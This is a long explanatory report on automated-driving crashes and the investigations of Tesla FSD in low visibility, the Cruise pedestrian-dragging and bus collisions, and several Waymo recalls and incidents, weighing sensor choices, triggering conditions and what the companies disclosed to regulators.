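The first row is the best evidence that Tesla could have foreseen the condition, since a company would build a detector for impaired cameras only if it expected something to impair them. Low sun and fog are also familiar to anyone who drives, and NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) describes them, along with dust, as "relatively common". In ISO 21448's terms, this was a known hazardous scenario by 2021 at the latest, and the function Tesla built to address it did not work well enough.

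The events of June 2024 are more ambiguous. Tesla started work the day after reporting a death, which suggests that the crash prompted the update, and NHTSA's summary of the preliminary evaluation refers to updates made in response to known crashes. Tesla deserves credit for trying to improve the function before NHTSA opened its investigation. But it started work seven months after the crash, and it is not publicly known when its engineers first learned about the crash.

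During the preliminary evaluation, Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency wrote in July 2026 that the document "appears particularly relevant" to changes in degradation detection and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. NHTSA requested the related emails, test records and safety assessments. The document is not public, and its title is not enough to establish what Tesla's engineers had concluded or whether management agreed.

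NHTSA is also examining what Tesla told drivers. In its letter, it lists 15 public statements and asks whether each implies more capability than the system has. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Elon Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions", replying to a post with a video that said it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Both statements came well after the Rimrock crash and cannot explain what that driver believed, but they matter for later drivers because Tesla leaves it to the driver to decide whether conditions are suitable for FSD. NHTSA suspected as early as 2024 that some drivers did not know this was their responsibility. Tesla has repeatedly said that the system cannot drive itself and that drivers must be ready to intervene.

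### The case for cameras alone

Musk has argued that people drive by eyesight, so cars should be able to drive with cameras. This is reasonable as a claim about what is possible, but it is a poor defence in low sun, since human eyesight had apparently already failed at Rimrock before the Tesla arrived. People also cope with glare by squinting, lowering a visor and slowing down, and a system with fixed cameras needs substitutes for these.

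His more technical argument is that a second sensor can make matters worse. When the camera shows a clear road and the radar detects an obstacle, the software has to choose between them, and a wrong choice causes either a crash or needless braking. In messages quoted in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), Musk wrote that vision had become so good that "radar actually reduces signal/noise". He conceded in the same exchange that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed.

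Sensors do conflict, and the benefit of a second sensor depends on the rule for combining it with the first. As an invented example, suppose that in glare the camera recognises 50% of stopped cars and the radar 80%, and that their misses are independent. Software that requires both to agree, as Tesla's emergency braking did at Williston, detects 40% of the cars, which is worse than the camera alone. Software that accepts either detects 90%, but it can also cause more false alarms. If the camera causes one false alarm in 10,000 kilometres and the radar causes ten, accepting either causes up to eleven.

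How much weight to give false alarms is disputed. NHTSA closed a separate investigation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas on 2 July 2026, the day it sent the "Radar Saves Us" letter, because it had found little demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). Tesla can cite the closure as support for its current design. The closure also suggests that a somewhat more cautious system might be tolerable, although a car that braked much more often could put the traffic behind it in more danger.

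Tesla's main technical answer to glare is direct photon counting, which it presented in an April 2025 earnings call. The term seems to mean that the software uses the raw light reading from each pixel, before the camera processes it into a picture for human eyes. This could help because processing can erase small differences in brightness. For example, if a raw image has 4,096 levels of brightness and the processed one has 256, simple scaling would reduce a 10-level difference between a backlit car and the road to less than one level, and the car could disappear.

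But raw data cannot recover detail from a saturated pixel or restore light that fog droplets have scattered away. The claim that it "eliminates" degradation therefore goes beyond what one would expect from the method. NHTSA has asked for the test results, the hardware and software versions with the function, and an assessment of whether it would have improved detection in each crash.

Tesla has made other changes since. Its executives said in April 2026 that it had changed cameras on older vehicles to address the problem, TTNews reports. In November 2026, version 15 of FSD adjusted how the car controls its speed in bad weather, according to *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an article that its Chinese publisher labels as AI-generated. If that is right, the change is sensible, because a slower car needs less warning. So far, the only evidence that it works is owners' accounts of driving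 in fog, which Musk endorsed.

### The case for radar or lidar

Radar works in direct sunlight, and it loses little signal in fog and dust because its wavelength, about 4 millimetres at 77 gigahertz, is hundreds of times the size of a typical fog droplet. Tesla engineers made a similar argument in 2021, according to Electrek, warning Musk that cameras blinded by rain or sun could cause crashes.

The radar Tesla removed might not have saved Johna Story, because the 4Runner was stationary and conventional radar software discounts stationary echoes. Teslas with radar had hit parked fire engines and other stopped vehicles for years. Radar would have been more useful in the crashes where FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead if that vehicle was moving, but NHTSA has not said whether any of them were.

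High-resolution radar, which measures height well enough to distinguish a stopped car from a bridge, would be a better candidate at Rimrock. Electrek, a persistent critic of Tesla's decision, says such radars have been available for years. 试驾备忘录 reports that Tesla developed one itself and fitted it to some Model S and Model X cars, then abandoned it, saying cameras alone performed better overall. Comparing the two set-ups in glare and fog would do much to settle the question. NHTSA has asked Tesla for any validation it did in reduced visibility before or after the 2021 switch to cameras alone, and for any comparisons between configurations.

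A second sensor would also make degradation easier to detect. If radar tracks a moving car 60 metres ahead and the camera detects nothing in the lane, the disagreement is a sign that something is wrong with one of them. The software could slow down in response without deciding at once which sensor is right, although Musk treats such conflicts as a source of confusion. A car with only cameras has no independent measurement to show when they have been blinded.

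Lidar helps less in fog and dust, which scatter its laser pulses too, but it emits its own light and so does not rely on contrast to detect a backlit vehicle. Cost used to be a strong argument against lidar, but in China its price has fallen to around a thousand yuan (about $140), and cars selling for about 100,000 yuan now carry it, according to 试驾备忘录. Most large Chinese manufacturers combine several types of sensor, as do nearly all other developers of autonomous vehicles. Their choices show that the technology is affordable, but not that it reduces crashes in glare or fog. No public data compare such crashes in cars with and without radar or lidar.

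Musk could therefore still be right that a camera-only car can be safer overall, since most driving happens in good visibility, but that would not excuse the failures in poor visibility. A developer that gives up a sensor unaffected by sunlight needs to show that its replacement works in the same conditions, and the crashes NHTSA reviewed suggest that Tesla's did not.

### Where the inquiry stands

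Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer the July letter. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those on "Radar Saves Us", photon counting and the details of each crash. As of early December 2026, no answer appears to be public.

Tesla may nevertheless have answered. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), it asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its first response permanently confidential, arguing that competitors could use the information and that "nefarious actors" could smear its brand. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records a later response with no public version. Reuters' *Tesla wants US to withhold all answers on robotaxi deployment* (2025) reports that Tesla also sought confidentiality for its answers to NHTSA's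 questions about its robotaxis, including their safety in poor weather. Some of the details may deserve protection, but drivers who use FSD need to know how far away it can recognise a car in fog.

Story's daughter sued Tesla and the driver, and the case settled in 2026 on undisclosed terms, so the evidence won't be presented at a trial. Tesla does not appear to have issued a recall over degradation detection since then, and EA26002 is probably still open. If NHTSA finds a safety defect and Tesla declines to recall the cars, a panel would decide whether the agency should force a recall, according to *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode* (Marquette, 2026).

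## San Francisco, 2023: a pedestrian under the car and a bending bus

On the night of 2 October 2023, a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath it. The car had lidar, which Tesla's cars lack, and first detected her 38 seconds before hitting her. Nobody was inside to intervene. The woman survived with severe injuries.

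Most of the public evidence comes from two investigations that Cruise paid for. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined Cruise's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent looked for technical causes. Cruise (2024) released both reports, but Exponent's was heavily redacted. Stanford CIS (2024), a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, describes Exponent as a firm known for working with defendants. Exponent's findings against Cruise are therefore more convincing than those in the company's favour.

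### Thrown into the robotaxi's lane

The robotaxi was waiting at a red light in the kerbside lane, with a Nissan Sentra on its left. When the light turned green, both cars drove towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction. The table combines Exponent's timings with the merged timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* by Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University.

| Seconds before the robotaxi hit her | Robotaxi's speed (mph) | Event | Robotaxi's tracking |
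|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9 | 5.5 | She enters the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal | Steady, labelled as a pedestrian |
| 5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | Steady |
| 4.7 | 15.0 | She pauses in the Nissan's lane, facing oncoming traffic | Steady |
| 2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | Steady |
| 2.0 | About 17.6 | The Nissan is carrying her along | Lost, then intermittent |
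| 0.78 | 18.4 | She lands face down in the robotaxi's lane | Intermittent |
| 0.25 | 19.1 | The robotaxi commands braking and steers right | Registers only occupied space |
| 0 | 18.6 | The robotaxi hits her | – |

The robotaxi detected and labelled the woman correctly until the Nissan hit her. Cruise's software predicted a path for each road user, and its planner checked whether any of those paths would cross the robotaxi's own. By 4.8 seconds before impact, the predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but Exponent found that the system "did not consider the potential" of one, so the robotaxi kept accelerating. This first weakness looks like an insufficiency of specification, since the planner had the necessary predictions but no rule for comparing them with each other.

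The tracking failure that followed was a performance insufficiency. The software last labelled the pedestrian correctly 0.3 seconds before impact. But Cruise had chosen a more cautious default than Uber had in Tempe, treating any unidentified object as a possible person.

That default took effect too late. When she landed, the robotaxi was 6.55 metres from the point where it hit her. From 18.4 mph, a car braking at 7 m/s² needs 4.8 metres to stop, which left about 0.2 seconds for the software and brakes to respond. Exponent likewise calculated that a braking request at the moment she landed would have just avoided contact. The request came half a second later, and the car had lost only 0.5 mph when it hit her.

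### What a careful driver could have done

No human could have reacted in 0.2 seconds, but a driver who responded when the Nissan hit the pedestrian would have had a better chance of avoiding her. Exponent still concluded that a reasonable driver would probably have hit her. It allowed 2 to 3 seconds for a driver to react to an unexpected hazard at night and 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake, which is at least 3.1 seconds in total. The robotaxi reached her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan hit her.

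However, the robotaxi was about 23 metres from the point of impact when the Nissan hit the pedestrian. It covered that distance in 2.9 seconds because it barely slowed down, and a braking car would have taken longer. A driver who reacted in 2 seconds and then braked at 7 m/s² would have stopped in about 20 metres, while one who reacted in 2.5 seconds would still have hit her, but at low speed. Exponent may therefore be right about many drivers, but one who reacted quickly could have stopped in time.

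Software with a half-second delay would have needed only about 8 metres to stop. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's summary, which suggests the collision might have been unavoidable even if the system had reacted to the Nissan's impact.

The robotaxi's best opportunity to avoid hitting the woman came earlier, while she was crossing its lane. It more than doubled its speed during those 2.6 seconds because it predicted that she would be clear by the time it arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and Koopman (2024) argues in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* that this seems to apply whatever the signal shows.

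If the robotaxi had stayed at 13.5 mph after she left its lane, it would have been about 13 metres away when she landed in front of it. At that speed, a human who took 1.5 seconds to react could have stopped in about 12 metres, and software with a half-second delay in less than 6. These distances are estimates from a few recorded speeds, but they support Koopman's view that a more defensive approach might have prevented the collision.

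Cruise's staff called the scenario "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical", according to the Quinn Emanuel report. Koopman replies that it is quite foreseeable for a vehicle to hit a pedestrian and throw them into another lane. He gives no figures for how often this happens, and the exact sequence must be rare. But the planner only needed to account for a broader condition that was foreseeable, a person stranded between lanes of moving traffic. Koopman points out that she might also run back the way she came, and slowing down would protect her in both cases.

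NHTSA opened an investigation into Cruise in October 2023 after two reported crashes involving pedestrians and two public reports of its cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. These four reports suggest that the cars were driving too close to pedestrians, but they are too few to establish how often this happened.

### The pull-over manoeuvre

Cruise had programmed its cars to stay where they were after some collisions and to pull over out of traffic after many others. The choice depended on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was, and how severe it seemed. The second phase of the crash began when the software misjudged where on the car the impact had occurred.

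| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The software detects a collision and places it on the side of the car |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over the pedestrian |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's movement |
| 5.8 | Mismatched wheel speeds put the car into a degraded state, which orders a stop |
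| 8.8 | The car stops for good, about 6 metres farther on |

The software located the impact using the positions of objects it had been tracking just before contact. The car's own body hid most of the woman from the lidar sensors. They detected only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. The car responded to a side collision by pulling over to the edge of the outermost lane, whereas a frontal collision would have led to an emergency stop.

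The label made no difference at this stage, because the software treated every object other than a motor vehicle as it would a pedestrian. Better recognition would have helped only if the software had also located her correctly.

A second error then sent the car forward. It had already stopped in the outermost lane, which should have satisfied the pull-over rule, but Cruise's map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not treat the spot as a place to stop. With a correct map, the car might have stayed still despite misjudging the impact. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. The map error is harder to classify, since wrong map data resembles a defect more than a design weakness. Koopman argues that a robotaxi has to cope with such errors because they are inevitable.

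The car had other evidence that something was underneath it. A side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The software treated the spinning wheel, another sign, as a problem with the car's movement and did not infer that a person was trapped. That response still helped her by ending a manoeuvre that could have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres).

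Exponent's comparison with a human driver is damaging to its client. The robotaxi stood still for a twentieth of a second before driving on, whereas Exponent concluded that an alert driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Stopping to investigate takes no special skill or fast reactions.

Cruise's remote assistants, contractors in Arizona, were connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. One of them later described seeing the pedestrian flung onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps. If the car had waited even ten seconds for their approval, someone could have told it to stay where it was, and the delay would only have blocked one lane for slightly longer. Koopman suspects that public criticism of Cruise's cars for blocking traffic influenced the decision to let them pull over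 without approval, but the investigators did not establish why Cruise chose that design.

### Whether a person under the car is a triggering condition

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed on 2 November, describes a collision with "a pedestrian positioned low on the ground" in the car's path. That is close to a triggering condition under ISO 21448, but the more precise condition was a person partly under the car and mostly hidden from its lidar.

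This condition would have been harmless if the car had stayed still. It became dangerous when combined with Cruise's rule for pulling over after a seemingly minor collision, which allowed the car to move after hitting a presumed person without first confirming where that person was. Because the rule was part of the software, this missing requirement counts as a specification insufficiency, alongside the performance insufficiency of failing to locate her.

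A person under the car arguably doesn't belong on a list of triggering conditions, because such lists usually describe what a car may encounter, such as fog or a worn lane line. In San Francisco, the robotaxi had itself run the woman over less than two seconds before. An engineer going through weather, road layouts and other road users might never think of this case. The engineer would be more likely to find it by examining each manoeuvre the car can make and asking when it could hurt someone. Pulling over, for example, could obviously hurt a person who is under the car.

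A later incident shows that the condition can also arise without the car running anyone over. On 8 May 2025, also in San Francisco, a person on an e-scooter rode into a stationary, unoccupied Zoox robotaxi and fell beside it. The robotaxi then began to move but did not touch the rider. Zoox explained in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) that a car that was stationary or moving at less than 0.5 metres a second could lose track of a person lying right next to it and start moving. The company recalled the software on 270 vehicles.

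A person on the ground close to the car therefore belongs on the list of triggering conditions, however they got there. Developers also need to analyse their cars' own manoeuvres, because one failure can create the triggering condition for the next. Cruise had done part of this analysis. It had specified an emergency stop for frontal collisions with people, so it evidently knew that moving could be dangerous, but it had not allowed for the software misjudging where the person was. By May 2025, Zoox also had Cruise's public recall as a warning about people on the ground near a robotaxi.

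Cruise recalled 950 systems to correct their collision detection, and said that with the update the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. The recall did not address the first phase, in which the car accelerated towards the crosswalk and did not respond to the coming collision in the next lane.

### Koopman's case against Cruise's account

Cruise emphasised that the Nissan's driver had caused the accident and fled. That driver did cause the first impact, and the police found them most at fault. They also cited the pedestrian, who had crossed against the signal. Quinn Emanuel wrote that the accident would not have happened without the hit-and-run driver. Koopman accepts this but points out that the Nissan's driver had no part in the Cruise car's decision to pull over.

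Koopman also objects to Exponent changing its standard of comparison. Exponent relies on the software's prediction that the pedestrian will be out of the way when the robotaxi accelerates towards her, as if the software could predict better than a cautious human. It then compares the robotaxi's failure to avoid her with the performance of an ordinary driver, who could not have reacted in time, even though developers promote robotaxis partly for their better sensors and faster reactions. Koopman's criticism is fair, although a comparison with human drivers is still useful for judging whether the car made the roads more dangerous.

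The two sides also disagree about how rare such a crash is. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive at the time, called the crash an "extremely rare event" and an "edge case". In the recall report, Cruise estimated that its collision detection could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. If each of the fleet's 950 systems drove 100 miles a day, that would mean one such collision roughly every 15 weeks to three years. Koopman notes that road deaths are also commonly counted per 100 million miles.

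Koopman would have kept a safety driver in the car, who could have stopped it from pulling over. He thinks Cruise removed its safety drivers too early, for business and publicity reasons. A safety driver may be looking elsewhere, as in Tempe, but stopping a car that has just run someone over takes much less vigilance than anticipating the collision. More broadly, he criticizes the "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for the safe stop a robotaxi should reach when something goes wrong. SAE defines this only as a stable, stationary state that reduces the risk of a crash, and moving to the roadside to reach it can add risk.

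Koopman worked from Cruise's own investigations and could not see the redacted material, so he could not test every explanation. But he and Exponent largely agree on the facts of the second phase.

### The articulated bus

Six months earlier, on 23 March 2023, another driverless Cruise car had run into the back of a San Francisco city bus at about 10 mph. Nobody was hurt. Claims Journal (2023) reports moderate damage to the car. The bus was articulated, with two sections joined by a connection that let it bend in the middle.

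The bus had pulled out from a stop into the lane ahead of the robotaxi. At first the software detected both sections and correctly identified the bus as a vehicle that could bend. It therefore predicted the rear section's movement from the front's, since the rear of an articulated vehicle normally follows the front. As the bus moved into the lane, its rear section completely hid the front one. The software treated the hidden front as still moving forward and pulling the rear along, although the bus was slowing down.

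Suppose, using invented numbers, that the bus and the robotaxi are both travelling at 20 mph, 12 metres apart, when the bus brakes at 2 m/s². If the robotaxi holds its speed, the gap shrinks to 3 metres in three seconds. The software can measure that gap and still delay braking, because it predicts that the bus is about to pull away. That prediction depends on the bus's front section, which the software can no longer see. Cruise confirmed in *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* that the car had reacted to the predicted actions of the front section and not to the actual actions of the rear one.

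Software that modelled the bus as a rigid box would probably have braked earlier, because it would have had only the visible rear to go on. Cruise's more detailed model kept relying on the front of the bus after losing sight of it. It needed a rule for when this information was out of date, and the lack of one was an insufficiency of specification. The software made the opposite mistake in the pedestrian crash, when it stopped tracking a woman it could no longer see, whom another car had just hit a few metres away.

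Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) of 3 April lists three circumstances that had to coincide. The software had to perceive both sections of the articulated bus at first, the rear section then had to hide the front one completely, and the bus had to slow down close to the robotaxi within a few seconds. Together, these circumstances describe a triggering condition well, and much more narrowly than "an articulated bus" does.

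Bending vehicles were foreseeable. *nuScenes* (2019), a public collection of labelled driving data, has separate labels for bendy and rigid buses, although its detection and tracking contests merge the two. Cruise said its cars encountered such buses every day, and its software already modelled how they bend. The company also called this bus's behaviour "reasonable and predictable". Buses routinely pull out at an angle and then slow for traffic.

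Cruise nevertheless called the problem exceptionally rare. It reported no similar collision in more than a million driverless miles, and simulations suggested that one was very unlikely even in similar conditions. The simulations are better evidence than the mileage, because Cruise introduced the faulty behaviour in a software release on 12 January 2023, ten weeks before the crash, and miles driven before then could not have exposed it. Cruise's tests of the new version apparently either did not include a slowing bus with a hidden front section or did not catch the error.

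Cruise updated the software in all its cars on 25 March, two days after the crash, and said the error would not recur. The recall covered 300 systems and applied to articulated lorries as well as buses. Cruise did not explain how the new software predicted the movement of articulated vehicles, so outsiders cannot tell whether it now gave priority to the visible section or only corrected this case.

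### What Cruise told regulators

Cruise's failure to disclose the dragging explains much of what later happened to the company. By the morning after the crash, more than 100 employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. In meetings with regulators that day, Cruise's staff played or tried to play the full video without mentioning the dragging, and poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA. Journalists saw a version of the video that ended before the dragging.

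California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, accusing the company of failing to disclose the pull-over manoeuvre. Vogt resigned, Cruise dismissed nine executives, and it later laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The pedestrian reportedly received a settlement of $8 million to $12 million.

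Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that employees had intentionally misled regulators. Ten months later, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, Claims Journal (2024) reports. The U.S. Attorney's Office in San Francisco announced a $500,000 criminal fine and a deferred prosecution agreement. NHTSA had already fined the company $1.5 million for its incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024).

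The agreement lasts three years, until November 2027. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, before the company had resumed driverless service, so the corrected collision software was never tested on public roads without a human in the car.

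## Waymo and Avride: poles, chains, a towed truck and a child

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is the largest operator of driverless robotaxis in the United States. Its cars, like Cruise's, combine lidar, radar and cameras. Three of its recalls, in 2024 and 2025, followed low-speed collisions with things a human driver could easily have seen. None of the collisions injured anyone. The figures below come from Waymo's filings with NHTSA.

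| | Towed pickup | Utility pole | Gates and chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 2, on 11 December 2023 | 1, on 21 May 2024 | 16, from December 2022 to December 2024 |
| Weakness | Wrong prediction of the pickup's path | Low "damage score" for the pole, and no road edge on the map | Poor detection of the barrier, or a wrong response to it |
| Vehicles | 444 | 672 | 1,212 |
| Remedy | New software by 12 January 2024 | New software and map by 6 June 2024 | New software by 26 December 2024 |
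| Recall filed | 16 February 2024 | 10 June 2024 | 12 May 2025 |

Waymo owns all its cars and had updated every one of them before it filed each recall.

### A pickup towed backwards

A tow truck in Phoenix, Arizona, was driving straight along a shared turn lane in the middle of the road, towing a pickup backwards at an angle that left it partly in the lane to the right. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup.

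According to Waymo's submission to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the software could mispredict the movement of a towed vehicle whose rearmost wheels were turned. On a pickup towed backwards, those are the front wheels, and if they are turned, the pickup may never line up behind the tow truck. A pickup 5.5 metres long that trails at 20 degrees sticks out nearly 2 metres to one side.

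Waymo has not said what path its software predicted. The software may have predicted that the pickup would swing back into line, as an ordinary trailer would. If so, its prediction relied too much on how such vehicles normally move, as Cruise's had with an articulated bus nine months earlier.

Waymo called the configuration exceptionally rare, which is believable. But the second collision shows that a rare object could cause a crash each time a Waymo car came up behind it, because the cars, unlike the same number of human drivers, all had the same weakness.

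### A pole with a low "damage score"

The utility pole stood in an alley, also in Phoenix. A Waymo car with no passengers hit it at low speed while pulling over. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), Waymo lists four circumstances that had to coincide:

1. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the driveable surface.
2. The perception software gave the pole a low damage score.
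3. The pole was in the car's intended path.
4. Nothing else nearby would have made the car steer clear.

Waymo does not define the damage score, but it is presumably an estimate of how much harm the car would do by hitting something. A robotaxi needs such an estimate to avoid braking hard for every plastic bag. In this case the software evidently detected the pole but misestimated the harm of hitting it, which is a performance insufficiency.

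The map may have hidden this weakness for a long time, because most utility poles stand behind a kerb and a car that stays within the mapped edge of the road never has to assess them. In an alley without a kerb, the car lacked that protection. Waymo corrected both the software and the map, so either can now compensate for an error in the other.

### Gates and chains

In May 2024, NHTSA opened investigation PE24016 into 22 incidents involving Waymo cars, including 17 crashes. The agency wrote in *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024) that several were collisions with "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid". It initially cited seven collisions with gates or chains, and Waymo later reported nine more.

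A chain across a driveway is hard to detect because it is thin. Suppose a lidar's beams are 0.1 degrees apart vertically, an invented but realistic figure. At 30 metres the beams are about 5 centimetres apart, so a taut chain 1 centimetre thick can lie between two of them. At 10 metres the gap is still almost 2 centimetres. A sagging chain will cross some beams, but the software still has to decide whether a few points above the road belong to a solid object.

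Waymo cars have also hit gates, which are larger than poles and chains but move. NHTSA's *Report 30270-7308* describes a Waymo car in Los Angeles that reached an automatic gate in February 2024 as it was starting to close, and hit it at 8 mph. That December, also in Los Angeles, a gate arm rose for another vehicle, and a waiting Waymo car tried to proceed after it and hit the arm, according to NHTSA's *Report 30270-9561*. Human drivers know that such an arm often lets through one vehicle at a time, but software that detects the arm perfectly can still fail if it treats a raised arm as an open road.

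Waymo attributes the collisions to how its software detected the barrier or how it responded, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). Waymo also says that it had already identified these barriers as an area for improvement and was working on updates when NHTSA opened its investigation. The condition was therefore a known hazardous scenario under ISO 21448, and Waymo kept operating while it worked on a remedy. The low speeds and the absence of injuries partly justify that choice.

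Waymo says the new software "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions. In April 2025, four months after the update reached the last car, a Waymo car in Atlanta hit a gate arm at 5 mph. The arm had just risen to let the car in front through, according to NHTSA's *Report 30270-10561*. The collision shows that this condition could still cause a crash, but one more collision does not disprove Waymo's claim, especially as its fleet was growing.

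NHTSA closed the investigation in July 2025 without further action, citing two of Waymo's recalls, as Shepardson (2025) reports in *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior*. By then the agency had found 367 reports, including 109 crashes and one injury, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*.

### A child between stopped cars in Santa Monica

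At about 8:30 am on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. It then turned left into 24th Street with nobody on board. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the oncoming lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and ran across the road, passing between it and a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo car hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

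This account comes from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), which is preliminary but draws on video from the car and a school camera. NHTSA had earlier described the SUV as double-parked and noted other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school* reports that police said the girl had crossed away from the crosswalk and the guard.

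Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. Using its model of a fully attentive human driver, Waymo estimates that such a driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph.

The comparison is credible within limits. If both brake at 7 m/s², the model driver hits the girl at 14 mph instead of 6 by braking only 0.3 seconds later than the robotaxi. If the robotaxi took half a second to respond, the model driver took 0.8 seconds, which is quick. A driver who took 1.5 seconds would have hit her at the full 17 mph.

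The main objection to Waymo's model is that it assumes a human driver would have been in the same place at the same speed. Philip Koopman, the safety engineer who analysed the Cruise crash, told Axios in *Robot vs. human* (2026) that a careful driver would have adjusted to the chaos of the school drop-off or taken another route. He added that young drivers have faster reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman writes that a claim of unavoidability can "ring hollow" considering how a careful driver would have responded to the surroundings. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser who gave evidence in the Key Largo lawsuit, wants Waymo to release the video, including footage of what the girl was doing before she emerged.

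### Perception or approach speed

If Waymo's account is accurate, the crash was not caused by a perception failure. The Suburban hid the girl from the car's sensors, and the car braked hard once she appeared. The remaining question is whether the car approached too fast.

Its effect can be estimated without knowing how hard the car braked. Under steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over a given distance, whatever its starting speed. This car slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph before impact, so the square of its speed fell by 17² − 6², or 253. A car that braked equally hard from the same point at speed *v* would have hit her at the square root of *v*² − 253, in mph.

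| Speed when braking begins | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| 25 mph, the limit at the crash site | 19 mph |
| 20 mph | 12 mph |
| 17 mph, the actual speed | 6 mph |
| 16 mph | 2 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops short of her |

These figures slightly understate the benefit of a lower speed, because a slower car also covers less ground before its brakes act. They assume the girl appears when the car is at the same point on the road, whatever its speed. A slower car might also have missed her by arriving later, since she came from the left and had almost crossed in front of the car when she was hit near the right headlight.

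A human with the reactions in Waymo's model could also have stopped in time from about 13 mph. Koopman's objection is strong in this case because a fairly small reduction in speed would have prevented the collision.

It is harder to say whether 17 mph was unreasonable. The car was travelling 8 mph below the limit, so it may have slowed down for the conditions. But the limit had been 15 mph until about 40 feet (12 metres) before the impact, or 1.6 seconds away at 17 mph. The car may instead have kept to 15 mph until the sign and then sped up. The slower zone had legally ended, but the queue of cars outside the school and the risk of a child running out both extended beyond it.

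The triggering condition was a child hidden between stopped vehicles near a school at drop-off time, which is clearly foreseeable. The public evidence does not show whether the weakness was in specification or performance. It was an insufficiency of specification if Waymo had no rule for slowing beside gaps that could hide a child, and a performance insufficiency if Waymo had such a rule but the software underestimated the risk.

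No practical speed would prevent every collision of this kind. A child who runs at 3 metres a second from a gap 1 metre to the side is in front of the car a third of a second later, before the car has begun to brake. A developer has to choose a speed that makes such collisions rare and mild, and the right speed depends on how likely a child is to be there. A child is much more likely to be there outside a school at 8:30 on a weekday than on an ordinary street.

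The case against Waymo is thus mainly about caution, as is NHTSA's investigation, PE26001. The agency opened it on 28 January to establish whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" and how Waymo intends its cars to behave in and near school zones. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists the board's own inquiry as ongoing. As of early December 2026, neither agency appears to have published a conclusion. The collision was the second time a Waymo car had made contact with a child, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

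### School buses before and after an update

Waymo's traffic violations around school buses are a better test of whether its fixes last, because they have continued for more than a year. Waymo has reported no collisions from them.

US drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for buses but then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. Waymo already had a rule that its cars should not obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as obstructing it and make the car move on.

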